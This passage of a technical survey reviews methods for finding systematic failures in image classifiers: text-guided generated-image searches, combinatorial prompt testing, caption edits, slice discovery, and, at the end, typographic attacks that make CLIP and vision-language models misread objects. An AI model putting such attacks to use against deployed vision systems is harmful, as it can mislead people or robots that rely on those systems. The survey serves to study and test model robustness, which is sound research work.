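5. Generate images from the descriptions with a text-to-image model, and remove by hand any that contain a dog or lack a cat.

They ran this three times for each of five pairs of classes, with 100 images per run. CLIP chose between only the two classes in each pair. The table shows how many images in 100 fooled it on average, alongside the results for three other ways of choosing the words.

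| True class and wrong class | Second-order effects | Words most similar to v | Effects of switching neurons off | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Dog, deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird, frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship, truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship, automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The last column is a kind of control that SNAFUE lacked. Images made with words from randomly chosen neurons also showed odd objects next to a ship or a dog, but CLIP almost never misclassified them, so the oddness of the scenes can't explain the results. The comparison with similar words is convincing for most pairs but not for birds and frogs, where the results varied too much between runs to distinguish 8.0 from 5.0.

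Most of the success rates are low, which Gandelsman and colleagues attribute partly to their tools. The language model may leave out the true class, and the image generator may ignore part of a description. One neuron's effect can also cancel another's. The attack needs no optimisation, so producing thousands of images takes little compute. They suggest using the attack to compare interpretation methods, since a better understanding of the neurons should produce more successful attacks.

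The cause of an error is harder to isolate in these images than in a pasted photograph, because the generator creates a whole new scene that may contain several suspicious objects. Attribution maps for the published examples linked the errors mostly to these objects, but pasting one of them into an ordinary photograph of a ship would be a cleaner test.

Research on the underlying explanations has continued. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) seeks the best formula for a neuron, which Mu and Andreas's search could not guarantee. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) applies circuits, which are small subnetworks, to attacks that use written words. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) links features from layer to layer in a graph and uses it to trace individual errors. In one example, a network classified a photograph of a tiger cat as a boxer dog. The lower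 half of the photograph activated a chain of features leading to "tiger cat", while the upper half activated a competing chain leading to "boxer". An engineer could cut out the region that such a graph points to, paste it into other photographs of tiger cats, and check whether the network classifies those as boxers too.

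## Can a search over text descriptions find systematic failures?

With feature-level patches and pasted photographs, a person has to look at a set of pictures and work out what they have in common. In a search over text descriptions, the searcher instead starts by describing a condition, such as a fly on a flower, then generates many images of it with a text-to-image model and counts how often the classifier misclassifies them. If the description produces many more errors than the class name alone, the searcher has found a possible systematic error and already has a description of it.

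The descriptions can come from the classifier's own mistakes, from a list that an engineer writes in advance, or from captions of real photographs. In each case, the search only works if the generated images match the descriptions, and they often don't.

### Starting from the classifier's mistakes

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, look for a description z of images of class y such that

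P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y).

The left side is the classifier's failure rate on images that fit the description, and the right side is its failure rate on images of the class in general. They estimate both with images from Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google. Flamingo, a model that describes images, writes the captions. The search runs as follows:

1. Generate images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and keep the ones that the classifier gets badly wrong. An error counts only if the classifier's top three answers include neither the true class nor a close relative of it in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.
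2. Group these images by the wrong answer, and then by how similar they look to a pretrained network.
3. Caption the images in a group, split the captions into short sentences, and combine the sentences that best fit the whole group.
4. Generate new images from the combined caption and measure the failure rate again.
5. Add each sentence to the plain prompt by itself, then try dropping adjectives, to find a shorter caption that still causes the failure.

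One caption for flies mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background. Step 5 tests each detail separately, and only the flower passed. The table shows this result and two others for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Wiles and colleagues chose by hand which wrong classes to examine.

| True class and wrong class | Added sentence | Rate of the wrong answer, plain prompt | Rate with the sentence |
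|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, snow leopard | "the background is green" | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly, bee | "it is on a flower" | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, chain-link fence | "it is in a net" | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

The flower makes the error about 500 times as likely, and the net makes it more than 3,700 times as likely. These ratios are large mainly because the errors are so rare without the flower or the net. Wiles and colleagues generated images until 20 produced the chosen error, which took 1.4 million plain pictures of flies. Even when the fly is on a flower, the classifier labels it a bee in fewer than one in a hundred pictures.

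The generated images are also unusually easy to classify. The classifier's total failure rate was 0.48% on Imagen's flies and 8% on the flies in ImageNet's test set. The search can therefore show that flowers make failures more common, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often the classifier will fail in use.

The search can also caption only the failures that the generator happens to draw. For Persian cats, the search settled on a green background. When Wiles and colleagues prompted the generator for Persian cats walking in snow, the classifier predicted "snow leopard" five times as often as with the green background, and its total failure rate rose to 8.15%. Imagen presumably seldom draws a Persian cat in snow unless prompted to.

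### Covering a list of conditions

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, avoid this problem by asking for every condition explicitly. Their method, PromptAttack, starts from a list of properties and their possible values, such as viewpoints, colours and kinds of weather. A subgroup z is one combination of values, and a template turns it into a prompt. The risk of a classifier f on the subgroup is its expected loss there:

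R_f(z) = E[L(f(· | x), y)], with x and y drawn from the subgroup.

L could be, for example, one minus the classifier's confidence in the true class. Some of this risk may be unavoidable, because some images are ambiguous. Metzen and colleagues therefore subtract R_B(z), the risk of an ideal classifier that knows the true probability of each class. They rank subgroups by the difference, R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z), and call the highest-ranked subgroups systematic errors if the difference is large enough.

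Nobody can calculate this exactly, so they make four approximations:

- They average the loss over a small sample of images instead of taking the full expectation.
- They use images from Stable Diffusion, because real photographs of rare subgroups are scarce and seldom have labels for colour or weather.
- They examine one true class at a time and name it in the prompt. Drawing images first and labelling them afterwards would require a reliable labeller.
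- They treat R_B(z) as zero, and choose classes and conditions for which the right answer ought to be obvious.

They then replace the average with the median, in case the generator draws the wrong thing. Suppose 16 pictures are meant to show minivans. Thirteen have a loss of 0.02, while the other three show a lorry and have a loss of 1. The mean is about 0.20, which looks like a fault in the classifier, but the median is still 0.02. However, the median can also miss a genuine error that affects only a quarter of the subgroup.

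The number of subgroups grows very quickly with the number of properties. PromptAttack limits how many it tests by using combinatorial testing, a software engineering technique that covers every small combination of values, such as every pair, without testing every complete combination. For example, five properties with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 subgroups. The five properties form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 pairwise combinations to cover. Each prompt sets all five properties and so covers ten of these, and 16 well-chosen prompts can cover all 160.

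The same 16 prompts cover only 160 of the 10 × 64 = 640 triples (combinations of three values), or a quarter. An engineer who runs them will encounter every failure that needs two conditions, but only about one in four of those that need three. Covering every triple takes 64 prompts.

Metzen and colleagues chose subgroups that together covered every combination of values for any three attributes. For minivans, they listed 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, which make 18,720 possible subgroups. They tested 1,230 of these with 16 images each. This number is close to the minimum, since covering every combination of colour, background and weather takes at least 13 × 15 × 6 = 1,170 subgroups.

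Metzen and colleagues found that VGG16 classified 25% of images of a small orange minivan, seen from the rear in front of a snowy forest, as snowplows. For rear views, a vision transformer still predicted "minivan" when only one of the other four properties changed, but it predicted "snowplow" for 300 of 1,000 images when all four changed. They suggest that snow and the colour orange are associated with snowplows in the training data, and that a rear view hides the missing plough. A search that changed one condition at a time would have missed this failure. Covering every combination of three values doesn't guarantee finding a failure that needs more than three either, so finding this one may have involved a little luck.

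They also tested whether naming the conditions improves coverage. They divided cars into 100 subgroups by colour, background and type, then generated 40,000 images with the plain prompt "An image of a car" and 40,000 with prompts that named the subgroup. CLIP classified each image into a subgroup. At least one subgroup made up less than 0.01% of the images from the plain prompt, while every subgroup made up at least 0.5% of the images from the specific prompts. An even spread would give each subgroup 1%.

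To test whether PromptAttack could recover known errors, errors were planted in a classifier that used CLIP to tell cars from trucks. Besides "an image of a car" and "an image of a truck", CLIP was given extra phrases for a particular colour, background and type of car. The classifier counted an image's lowest similarity to the extra phrases as evidence for "truck", so only a car that matched all three, such as a red van in a forest, was likely to be classified as a truck.

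Across 20 planted errors, the search ranked the right subgroup at or near the top when it used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and at least 16 images per subgroup. Versions 2 and 2.1 did much worse, apparently because the car's colour leaked into the background. Five denoising steps were enough, even though using so few visibly degrades the images, so an image's match to the prompt seems to matter more than its realism.

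This test was easier than a real diagnosis in one respect, because the planted errors were based on the same lists of colours, backgrounds and types that the search used. An accidental fault may depend on something not on those lists.

### Editing a real photograph

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, start from a real photograph that already has a label. A captioning model describes it, a language model changes one thing in the caption, and a diffusion model changes the photograph to match. There are five kinds of edit:

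- Subject: the dogs that pull a sled change from huskies to schnauzers.
- Object: a hockey puck sits on a marble table instead of a wooden one.
- Background: the puck is in a busy arena, or outdoors in a thunderstorm.
- Adjective: the puck becomes large or rustic.
- Domain: the photograph becomes a painting or a sculpture.

Prabhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write about 600 examples of such edits and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-7B, a smaller language model. They kept its original weights fixed and trained only an addition to them, the product of two small matrices. They checked 500 edits by hand and found that 89% had changed the intended part of the caption.

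A text filter then discards edits that might change the true class. It uses a language model to measure similarity of meaning, and rejects an edit if the new words are too close to the class name. It also rejects new words too close to the ones they replace, since these would hardly change the picture. In the same sample of 500, the filter wrongly kept 1.6% of edits and wrongly discarded 2.8%.

Changing the photograph is harder, because a diffusion model given a slightly different caption tends to draw a completely different picture. Prabhu and colleagues first run the denoising process backwards, from the photograph to noise, and record the latents z_k along the way. Simply running it forwards again doesn't reproduce the photograph accurately. At each step, the model compares its prediction for the caption c with its prediction for an empty caption, and exaggerates the difference. Null-text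 inversion therefore adjusts the vector ∅_k that represents the empty caption, so as to minimise

‖z_{k−1} − S(ẑ_k, ∅_k, c)‖².

S is one denoising step and ẑ_k is the latent that the forward process has reached. The adjusted process returns to nearly the same photograph. Prabhu and colleagues can then insert the new caption while reusing some of the original attention maps, which help keep the rest of the picture unchanged.

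An image filter uses CLIP to check the result. In CLIP's space, the change from the old image to the new one should point in roughly the same direction as the change from the old caption to the new one. The new image must also be closer to the new caption than to the old one.

LANCE was tested on 15 ImageNet classes that have strong spurious features, with 50 photographs per class, and produced 781 edited images. The control was a set of the same photographs reconstructed without an edit. The baseline, LANCE-R, replaces a random word in the caption.

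| Model | Original | Reconstructed | LANCE-R | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Reconstructing the photographs without editing them barely changed accuracy, so passing a photograph through the generator doesn't by itself explain the errors. LANCE's edits lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 8.0 points, and every model lost more accuracy under them than under random edits. But when an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the model's top five predictions, ResNet-50 and CLIP lost more accuracy under the random edits.

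Background edits changed the models' confidence most, followed by domain edits. To find biases in particular classes, Prabhu and colleagues grouped edits with similar wording and looked for the groups that changed confidence most. ResNet-50's confidence in "dog sled" fell when the dogs changed breed, even to other breeds used for pulling sleds. Breed is a spurious feature here because it doesn't determine whether a sled is a dog sled. But they support this finding with example images instead of an accuracy for the class, so it is hard to judge how strong the bias is.

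### When the generator makes the mistake

A generator can produce an image that shows the wrong object or condition, or that looks unlike any real photograph. The search may then count the generator's mistake as a classifier failure.

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a plate in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier was right on only 2% of them, mainly because the plates were empty. Stable Diffusion almost always draws empty plates, while the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. With plates that looked like ImageNet's, moving from the plain prompt to the grass lowered accuracy from 90% to 75%. With empty plates and no grass, accuracy was 6%. Vendrow and colleagues also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, to confirm that its emptiness was the problem.

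To generate plates like ImageNet's, Vendrow and colleagues used Textual Inversion. For each class, this method learns a vector that acts as a new word in the prompt. Training adjusts only this vector, not the generator's weights, until prompts containing the new word reproduce the class's training images. An engineer can then ask for "a photo of a [new word] in the grass" and change one condition at a time. The researchers learned a word for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested 23 such changes.

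A simpler check, comparing results with and without grass in the prompt, would also have shown that the grass wasn't the cause. Stable Diffusion generates empty plates from the plain prompt too, so the classifier does badly on them either way. Wiles and colleagues always compare a description with the plain prompt, which protects them from this mistake. The comparison doesn't help if the added words change something else in the picture.

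Imagen sometimes draws the wrong object. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 of its pictures, ten for each of 200 classes. Of these, 3.95% did not show the requested class, and 1.45% showed something from the wrong WordNet family. Their main text gives only the second figure, which is more relevant because of how they count failures. That figure is higher than the 0.72% of fly-on-flower pictures that the classifier labelled as bees. Even a perfect classifier would produce this result if Imagen occasionally drew a bee when asked for a fly on a flower.

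The check also used only plain prompts, and longer ones cause more mistakes. When the prompt described a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, Imagen produced a picture with a lemon but no visible saltshaker. Even a plain class name can be ambiguous, since "walking stick" may mean a cane or an insect. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) reports that giving the generator a real photograph of the class along with its name reduces such errors but makes the images less varied.

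Comparing classifiers on the same prompts helps to show whether the pictures of flies actually showed bees. A ViT-B/8, a more accurate model, labelled only 0.0027% of flies on flowers as bees. If 0.72% of the pictures had shown bees, it should have recognised most of them, so most of the ResNet-50's errors were probably real misclassifications. Metzen and colleagues make the same argument about their minivans, since a ConvNeXt labelled only 1% of them as snowplows, while VGG16 labelled 25% that way.

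Agreement between classifiers is ambiguous for the same reason. Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 generated images that fooled a ResNet-50, and 78% of them also fooled a second ResNet-50 that differed only in its random starting point. The two networks may share a fault, but an image that showed the wrong object would also count as an error for both.

Real photographs avoid the problem. The classifier labeled none of 30 pictures of flies from Google's image search as bees, but it labeled two of 30 pictures of flies on flowers as bees. The number of crayfish pictures it labeled "chain-link fence" rose from zero to four when the crayfish were in a net. These numbers are small, but both changes are in the expected direction.

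In a larger check, Wiles and colleagues took failures they had found for 36 more pairs of classes and looked for each in about 100 real pictures. Only six pairs produced the predicted wrong answer at all. They suggest that there were too few pictures to reveal the others. That may be true of the rarer failures, but the classifier had labeled 75% of generated envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls, and 42% of generated white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs. If real objects had the same effect, 100 pictures should have been enough to reveal these failures. Either the image search returned pictures that did not fit the description, or the generated pictures contained something unusual.

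PromptAttack's median protects against images of the wrong object only while they are a minority of the subgroup. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that if most of a subgroup's images show the wrong object, the search will report an error where the classifier was right. They see no reliable way to catch this without a person checking.

For LANCE, 15 people examined 50 edited images and judged that the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. The other 5% matters because the drops in accuracy are small. Suppose a classifier is marked wrong on all of those images and is as accurate as before on the rest. ConvNeXt's accuracy would fall from 85.4% to 0.95 × 85.4% = 81.1%, close to the measured 81.2%. The same calculation accounts for 4.0 of the 5.8 points that ResNet-50 lost, and 2.8 of the 8.0 that CLIP lost. A sample of 50 images is too small to estimate the proportion of label errors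 precisely, but these errors could explain much of LANCE's effect on some models. In one such error, the editor replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a photograph labelled "space bar".

A generated image may show the right object but not the condition its prompt describes. In PromptAttack's test with cars, CLIP classified about 89% of images as showing the requested subgroup, but the image generator followed the minivan prompts less reliably. One prompt that led a classifier to predict "pickup" asked for people in the background, but many of the images contained none. Prompts with "lightning" usually produced well-lit scenes without lightning. The classifier may have failed on these images, but an engineer who responded by collecting photographs of minivans in thunderstorms would be addressing the wrong condition.

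Metzen and colleagues also used PromptAttack to look for a racist error, in which a classifier confuses people with apes. For some prompts, including one for old African men with long hair, up to 25% of the images scored higher for "ape" than for the human class. They ignored the classifier's other classes, one of which may have scored higher still. They also note that the images resembled one another and probably represented a narrower group than the prompt described. Any such error is serious, but we can't tell from the prompt which people it affects.

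In the study of LANCE's images, people rated how well each edit had worked on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.7, and background edits scored lowest at 3.3, partly because the generator sometimes changed the wrong region. Since background edits also had the largest effect on the classifiers, some of that effect may have come from unintended changes. Other edits introduced stereotypes. When the caption changed from "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender.

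Vendrow and colleagues filter their images with CLIP, using one score for the object and another for the condition. The proportion that passed ranged from 92.6% for plain prompts to 29.9% for prompts that added a person. Online workers confirmed that filtering increased the share of images showing both the object and the condition. However, the threshold for the object is strict enough to reject a fifth of real ImageNet photographs. The filter probably removes some correct images that are hard to recognise, which are the ones a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

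Models may fail on generated images because the images look unnatural. LANCE's reconstructed photographs are a good control for flaws introduced by the generator, although editing an image changes it much more than reconstructing it does. People rated the edited images 4.2 out of 5 for realism. Metzen and colleagues collected 16 real photographs that matched their example of an orange minivan in the snow. The classifiers labeled between 6 and 8 of the photographs as snowplows, so the failure isn't confined to generated images.

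However, ConvNeXt made the mistake on 6 of the 16 real photographs (38%) but on only 1% of the generated ones. The sample is small, and Metzen and colleagues had picked the photographs for their close match to the prompt, but the gap is too large to ignore. The real photographs probably contained some cue that Stable Diffusion left out. Tests on generated images can therefore understate how often a classifier fails, as well as overstate it.

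### Do newer generators solve the problem?

These searches against ImageNet classifiers date from 2022 and 2023 and used Imagen or early versions of Stable Diffusion. Text-guided attacks from 2025 include the work of Hu and colleagues and DASH, by Augustin and colleagues. Hu and colleagues start from a sentence that the attacking image must fit, while DASH tests language-model queries against vision-language models.

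Better generators should draw the wrong object less often, but PromptAttack's results with Stable Diffusion 2 showed that a newer model is not always better for this purpose. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) examines why attractive images from modern generators still make poor training data. It identifies three likely causes: the generators distort texture and structure, they distort fine detail, and their images drift from the distribution of real images and become less diverse.

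The same flaws could affect tests of a classifier. Convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, so a distortion that people overlook might cause an error that no real photograph would. A lack of diversity would hide errors. Searches that rely on captions are also vulnerable to systematic errors in the captioning model. If a captioner regularly misdescribes an object, failures involving that object would get the wrong name. *Symbal* (2026) looks for such patterns in collections of images and their generated captions.

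## What do these attacks add to a search through real data?

It is simpler than attacking a model for an engineer who has labelled photographs to run the classifier on them and look for groups of mistakes with something in common. This is called slice discovery, where a slice is a group of examples in the data that share a property. In an early version, grouping the chest X-rays by a network's activations separated the images with drains from those without.

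The search must use photographs that the classifier was not trained on. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that deep networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few mistakes they make on that data are of little use in predicting how they will do on new images.

### Grouping the errors

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, group images by their CLIP vectors and by the kind of error the model makes. Their method fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several slices, by maximising

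Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ.

Here i indexes images and j indexes slices. P(j) is the share of images in slice j, zᵢ is an image's CLIP vector, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. With γ = 0, the method groups images only by the similarity of their CLIP vectors. A larger γ makes images in a slice more likely to share a true label and a prediction, such as flies that the model classifies as bees.

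Domino describes a slice by averaging the slice's CLIP vectors, subtracting the average for its most common class, and picking the best-matching phrase from a list of thousands. Without the subtraction, the best match for a slice of flies would probably just be "fly".

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each contained at least one slice of data on which the model was known to do badly, because the slice was rare in training, lacked a feature that usually accompanied the class, or had many wrong labels. Their method, Domino, found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In photographs, the description it ranked first correctly named the slice in 35% of the cases with rare slices and 41% of those with correlated features.

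Domino missed most of these failures, even though all of them were present in the data. On photographs with correlated features, the case closest to a spurious feature, its mixture model did worse than a baseline that only sorted images by true and predicted class.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, use a simpler tool. For each class, they train a linear classifier on CLIP vectors to predict whether the model under examination got an image right. The classifier's score for an image with CLIP vector z is w · z + b, where the vector w points from predicted errors towards predicted correct answers. They then score a specific caption by how well (c − r)/‖c − r‖ lines up with w, where c is the caption's vector and r is the vector for a more generic caption. The captions with the most negative scores describe the failure.

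They tested this on a model that classified celebrities as old or young, after training it mostly on older men and younger women. Older women and younger men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the linear classifier flagged as likely errors. In another test, they took 20 groups of five related classes and removed most training images of one class per group, such as beavers from the aquatic mammals. The caption for the depleted class ranked worst in 80% of the groups and among the worst two in 95%. Each group had only five captions to choose from, so guessing would have given 20% and 40%, and the figures aren't comparable with Domino's.

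The method also found a possible failure that nobody had planted. Front-to-back images made up 38% of the chest X-rays without fluid around the lungs, but 55% of the model's errors on those X-rays and 60% of the flagged images. The clearer back-to-front view requires a patient who can stand, so the model may have been using the front-to-back view as a sign of illness. This resembles the chest drain problem.

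Jain and colleagues' method finds only the most prominent failure in each class, while Domino can find several. Both methods need a fair number of errors. A ResNet-18 was 93% accurate on CIFAR-10, which left too few errors, so Jain and colleagues examined a weaker model trained on a fifth of the data. Switching to a weaker model doesn't help an engineer who wants to examine the better one.

### Searching a much larger collection

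AdaVision, the tool that Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, describe, replaces the small labelled set with LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion images and captions. A person directs the search:

1. The user enters a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images.
2. The model under examination processes them, and the user marks some results as passes, failures or off-topic.
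3. AdaVision combines the CLIP vectors of up to three earlier images, preferably failures, and searches at a point between the result and the vector for the topic.
4. A small classifier trained on the user's marks puts likely failures first in the next round. The user can also rename the topic as a pattern emerges.

The language model GPT-3 generates new topics, first from prompts such as "List some unexpected places to see a {LABEL}", and then from the topics that have already produced many failures.

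Gao and colleagues had 40 people with graduate training in machine learning test image classifiers, object detectors and captioning models. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and the same time with a plain CLIP search, without AdaVision's suggestions or adaptation. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Using it, 28 people found at least one topic that reached the threshold of eight or ten failures, depending on the task, compared with 16 using the plain search. They found, for example, that a classifier predicted microwaves in images of empty kitchen countertops and that Google's commercial detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow.

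The study shows that adapting the search helps, but not whether real images work better than generated ones, because both versions of the search used real images.

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino on six ImageNet classes. Each method proposed five descriptions per class. The researchers retrieved new images for each description and measured how often two classifiers named an object that was not in the picture.

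| Source of the description | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, with template phrases | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, with a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These averages exclude the Domino descriptions that made no sense or did not mention the class (62% of the template phrases and 33% of the captions).

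The large gap reflects the small size of the validation set more than the quality of clustering as a method. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, and ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, failed on 11.5% of them, or about six per class. Domino had to divide those six errors among five slices, while AdaVision drew on billions of images and 20 minutes of a person's attention per class.

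Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 from each AdaVision topic. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.2% on new images of those topics and from 76.7% to 90.6% on matching photographs from Google's image search, while overall ImageNet accuracy stayed at 88.4%. But fine-tuning on 600 ordinary pictures of the same six classes raised accuracy on the topics to 82.5%, so about half of the gain there didn't depend on knowing what the failures were.

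### Failures that are missing from the data

Domino's formula adds up terms for the images in the dataset, so a condition that no image shows contributes nothing, however badly the model would handle it. Such a condition also contributes nothing to the linear classifier's training. If a condition occurs in one of every 1,000 photographs of a class, the chance that 50 photographs of that class include no example is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95%.

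Wiles and colleagues used generated pictures to find three errors, such as labelling flies as bees, then looked for the same errors in ImageNet's test images. They found none, so no method of grouping errors could have revealed them there, even though two of the three occur in other real photographs.

*HiBug2* (2025), a slice discovery method, tries to guess which cases the validation set lacks. It either swaps one tag in a failing slice's description for a similar one or asks a GPT model to propose difficult cases. Checking these guesses still requires images.

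A larger collection helps, but even LAION-5B has gaps. Gao and colleagues dropped three of Domino's descriptions, including one of a large banana in an abandoned building, because they could find no matching pictures. CLIP's text search also gets worse as descriptions become more complicated. A text-to-image model can at least try to generate images that a search can't find.

Generated images are most useful for testing combinations of conditions. In real photographs, conditions tend to occur together, so a group of failures may share several of them. With a generator, an engineer can vary each condition separately. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) uses a method from experimental statistics to do this with few images. For k conditions with two values each, the method tests as few as 2^(k−p) of the 2^k combinations, where a larger p means a smaller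 test. Seven conditions, for example, have 128 combinations, but a test could use as few as eight. The method then calculates how much of the variation in the model's loss each condition explains.

In a test that small, though, it is hard to separate the effect of one condition from the joint effect of two others. When Metzen and colleagues analysed the minivans that classifiers mistook for snowplows, they needed at least three conditions together to explain most of the variation, so they could have blamed the wrong condition if they had run only a very small test.

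### Failures that may never occur

A condition's contribution to the overall error rate is how often it occurs multiplied by the model's error rate under it. A random sample of labelled photographs from where the model will be used gives an estimate of both. Generated images give an estimate of only the error rate, and only if they are realistic. AdaVision can't estimate frequency either, because it searches for failures instead of sampling at random.

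The frequency of a feature in generated images can't substitute for its frequency in real data. Wiles and colleagues looked at 100 crayfish generated by Imagen and found that 9% were blue, while an estimated 1 in 10,000 real crayfish turn blue. An engineer who relied on Imagen's frequencies would overestimate how common failures on blue crayfish are by a factor of about 900.

Metzen and colleagues reply that a rare condition can become common when a model moves to a new setting. That is a good reason to test combinations nobody has photographed, particularly if a mistake could injure someone. It's a weaker reason to spend money fixing every failure the tests find, because some of the combinations will never arise.

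Recent evidence on the realism of synthetic images is mixed. *What's in Common?* (2025) reports that models that answer questions about images generally did worse on synthetic scenes than on real ones, perhaps because the synthetic scenes had unusual backgrounds and object sizes. But Imagen's plain pictures were easier to classify than photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found that a network can easily tell even the best generated images from real ones, but that error on generated images roughly indicates how large the error is on real ones.

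*When Pretty Isn't Useful* reports less encouraging figures. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures from the generator Flux-dev scored 95.5% on new pictures from the same generator and 19.3% on real photographs. Both papers examined models trained on generated images, so neither result applies directly to a model trained on photographs. An engineer still has to check each suspected failure of such a model on real photographs.

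### The cost of labels and guesses

Error clustering needs a correct label for every image. To collect 50 examples of a condition that occurs once in 1,000 photographs, someone would have to label about 50,000. AdaVision's users mark only the images they retrieve. An image generated from a text prompt already has a label, though sometimes the wrong one, so the work shifts from labeling to computing. Wiles and colleagues generated 9.1 million images of Persian cats just to measure how often the plain prompt led to a prediction of "snow leopard".

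A prompt search like that of Metzen and colleagues can't find a failure outside its list of conditions. They add that some failures, such as those that depend on a scene's layout, are hard to describe in a prompt. Error clustering can group images of such failures even if no one has thought of the condition. Real collections also contain things that few people would think to list. ImageNet's training set includes an image of a lawnmower falling from the sky, which Wiles and colleagues expect a generator would almost never produce when asked for a lawnmower.

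But clustering still requires a guess when the groups are named. Domino and the method of Jain and colleagues both choose a name from a list of candidate phrases, and if no phrase describes a group well, developers don't know what new images to collect. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) therefore searches along dimensions that people have chosen beforehand. *CB-SLICE* takes its descriptions from a model that predicts human concepts before it predicts the class. It can then distinguish errors caused by a misjudged concept from errors on rare combinations of concepts that the model recognised correctly. However, someone has to train such a model, and the descriptions may suffer if the concepts are noisy or incomplete.

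### Has anyone compared the two directly?

None of the five main studies (Domino, the failure directions, AdaVision, and the prompt searches by Wiles et al. and Metzen et al.) compared error clustering with a generated-image search on the same model and with the same budget. No such comparison seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026 either, though one would be easy to miss in a literature this large.

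Gao and colleagues claim failure rates orders of magnitude higher than those of Wiles and colleagues. But the two papers' rates would differ a great deal even if the searches were equally good, because Wiles and colleagues used a stricter definition of an error and easier pictures. Their ResNet-50 failed on 0.48% of plain pictures of flies, while the one that Gao and colleagues tested failed on 15.7% of plain photographs from LAION-5B.

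A fair test would give both searches the same classifier and the same hours of human work and computing, then check the failures they report on fresh, labelled photographs. *GH-ESD* (2025) provides a benchmark that could help, in which experts have annotated real failures of object detectors and a segmentation model. Such a benchmark can't be used to score failures that are missing from its own images, and those are the failures generated images are supposed to add. The test would therefore also need new photographs of the conditions the generator suggested. DASH already combines the two approaches by going from generated images to real photographs.

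## Do the methods carry over to vision-language and language models?

The attacks on image classifiers could follow a gradient through a generator, and the classifier's mistakes were easy to recognise because its answers came from a fixed list of classes. A vision-language model's input still includes an image that an attacker can optimise, but the model replies in free-form text, so a person or an automated judge has to decide whether the reply is wrong. A text classifier also chooses its answers from a fixed list, but its input is made of discrete words, which an attacker cannot change in small steps.

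### A word that overrides the object

The simplest attack to carry over is the typographic attack, which adds a misleading word to a picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) found that some single neurons in CLIP respond to a concept in several forms, including photographs, drawings and written words. Typographic attacks exploit this. The Decoder, a news site, described an apple that CLIP labelled an iPod because of a handwritten note saying "iPod". In another example from Goh et al., when "iPod" was written eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP assigned a confidence of 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat".

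A copy-paste attack on CLIP can use written text as the pasted object, and CLIP's neurons suggest why this works. Dollar signs placed over a poodle activate a neuron for finance, and CLIP then labels the dog a piggy bank. If CLIP uses some of the same neurons for a thing and its name, an engineer can predict that a written label will bias CLIP towards the thing it names. OpenAI attributed this weakness to CLIP's high degree of abstraction. A classifier that had never learned to associate words with objects would presumably not have it.

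Later models still have the weakness. *SCAM* (2025) tests them on photographs of objects with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of the attack on household robots, reports that accuracy in that test fell by an average of 26% across 99 models. It also cites work that traces the effect to particular attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder. Many vision-language models pass the image through a similar encoder before a language model writes the reply. *SCAM* concludes that models such as LLaVA inherit the weakness from their encoders, although larger language models reduced it.

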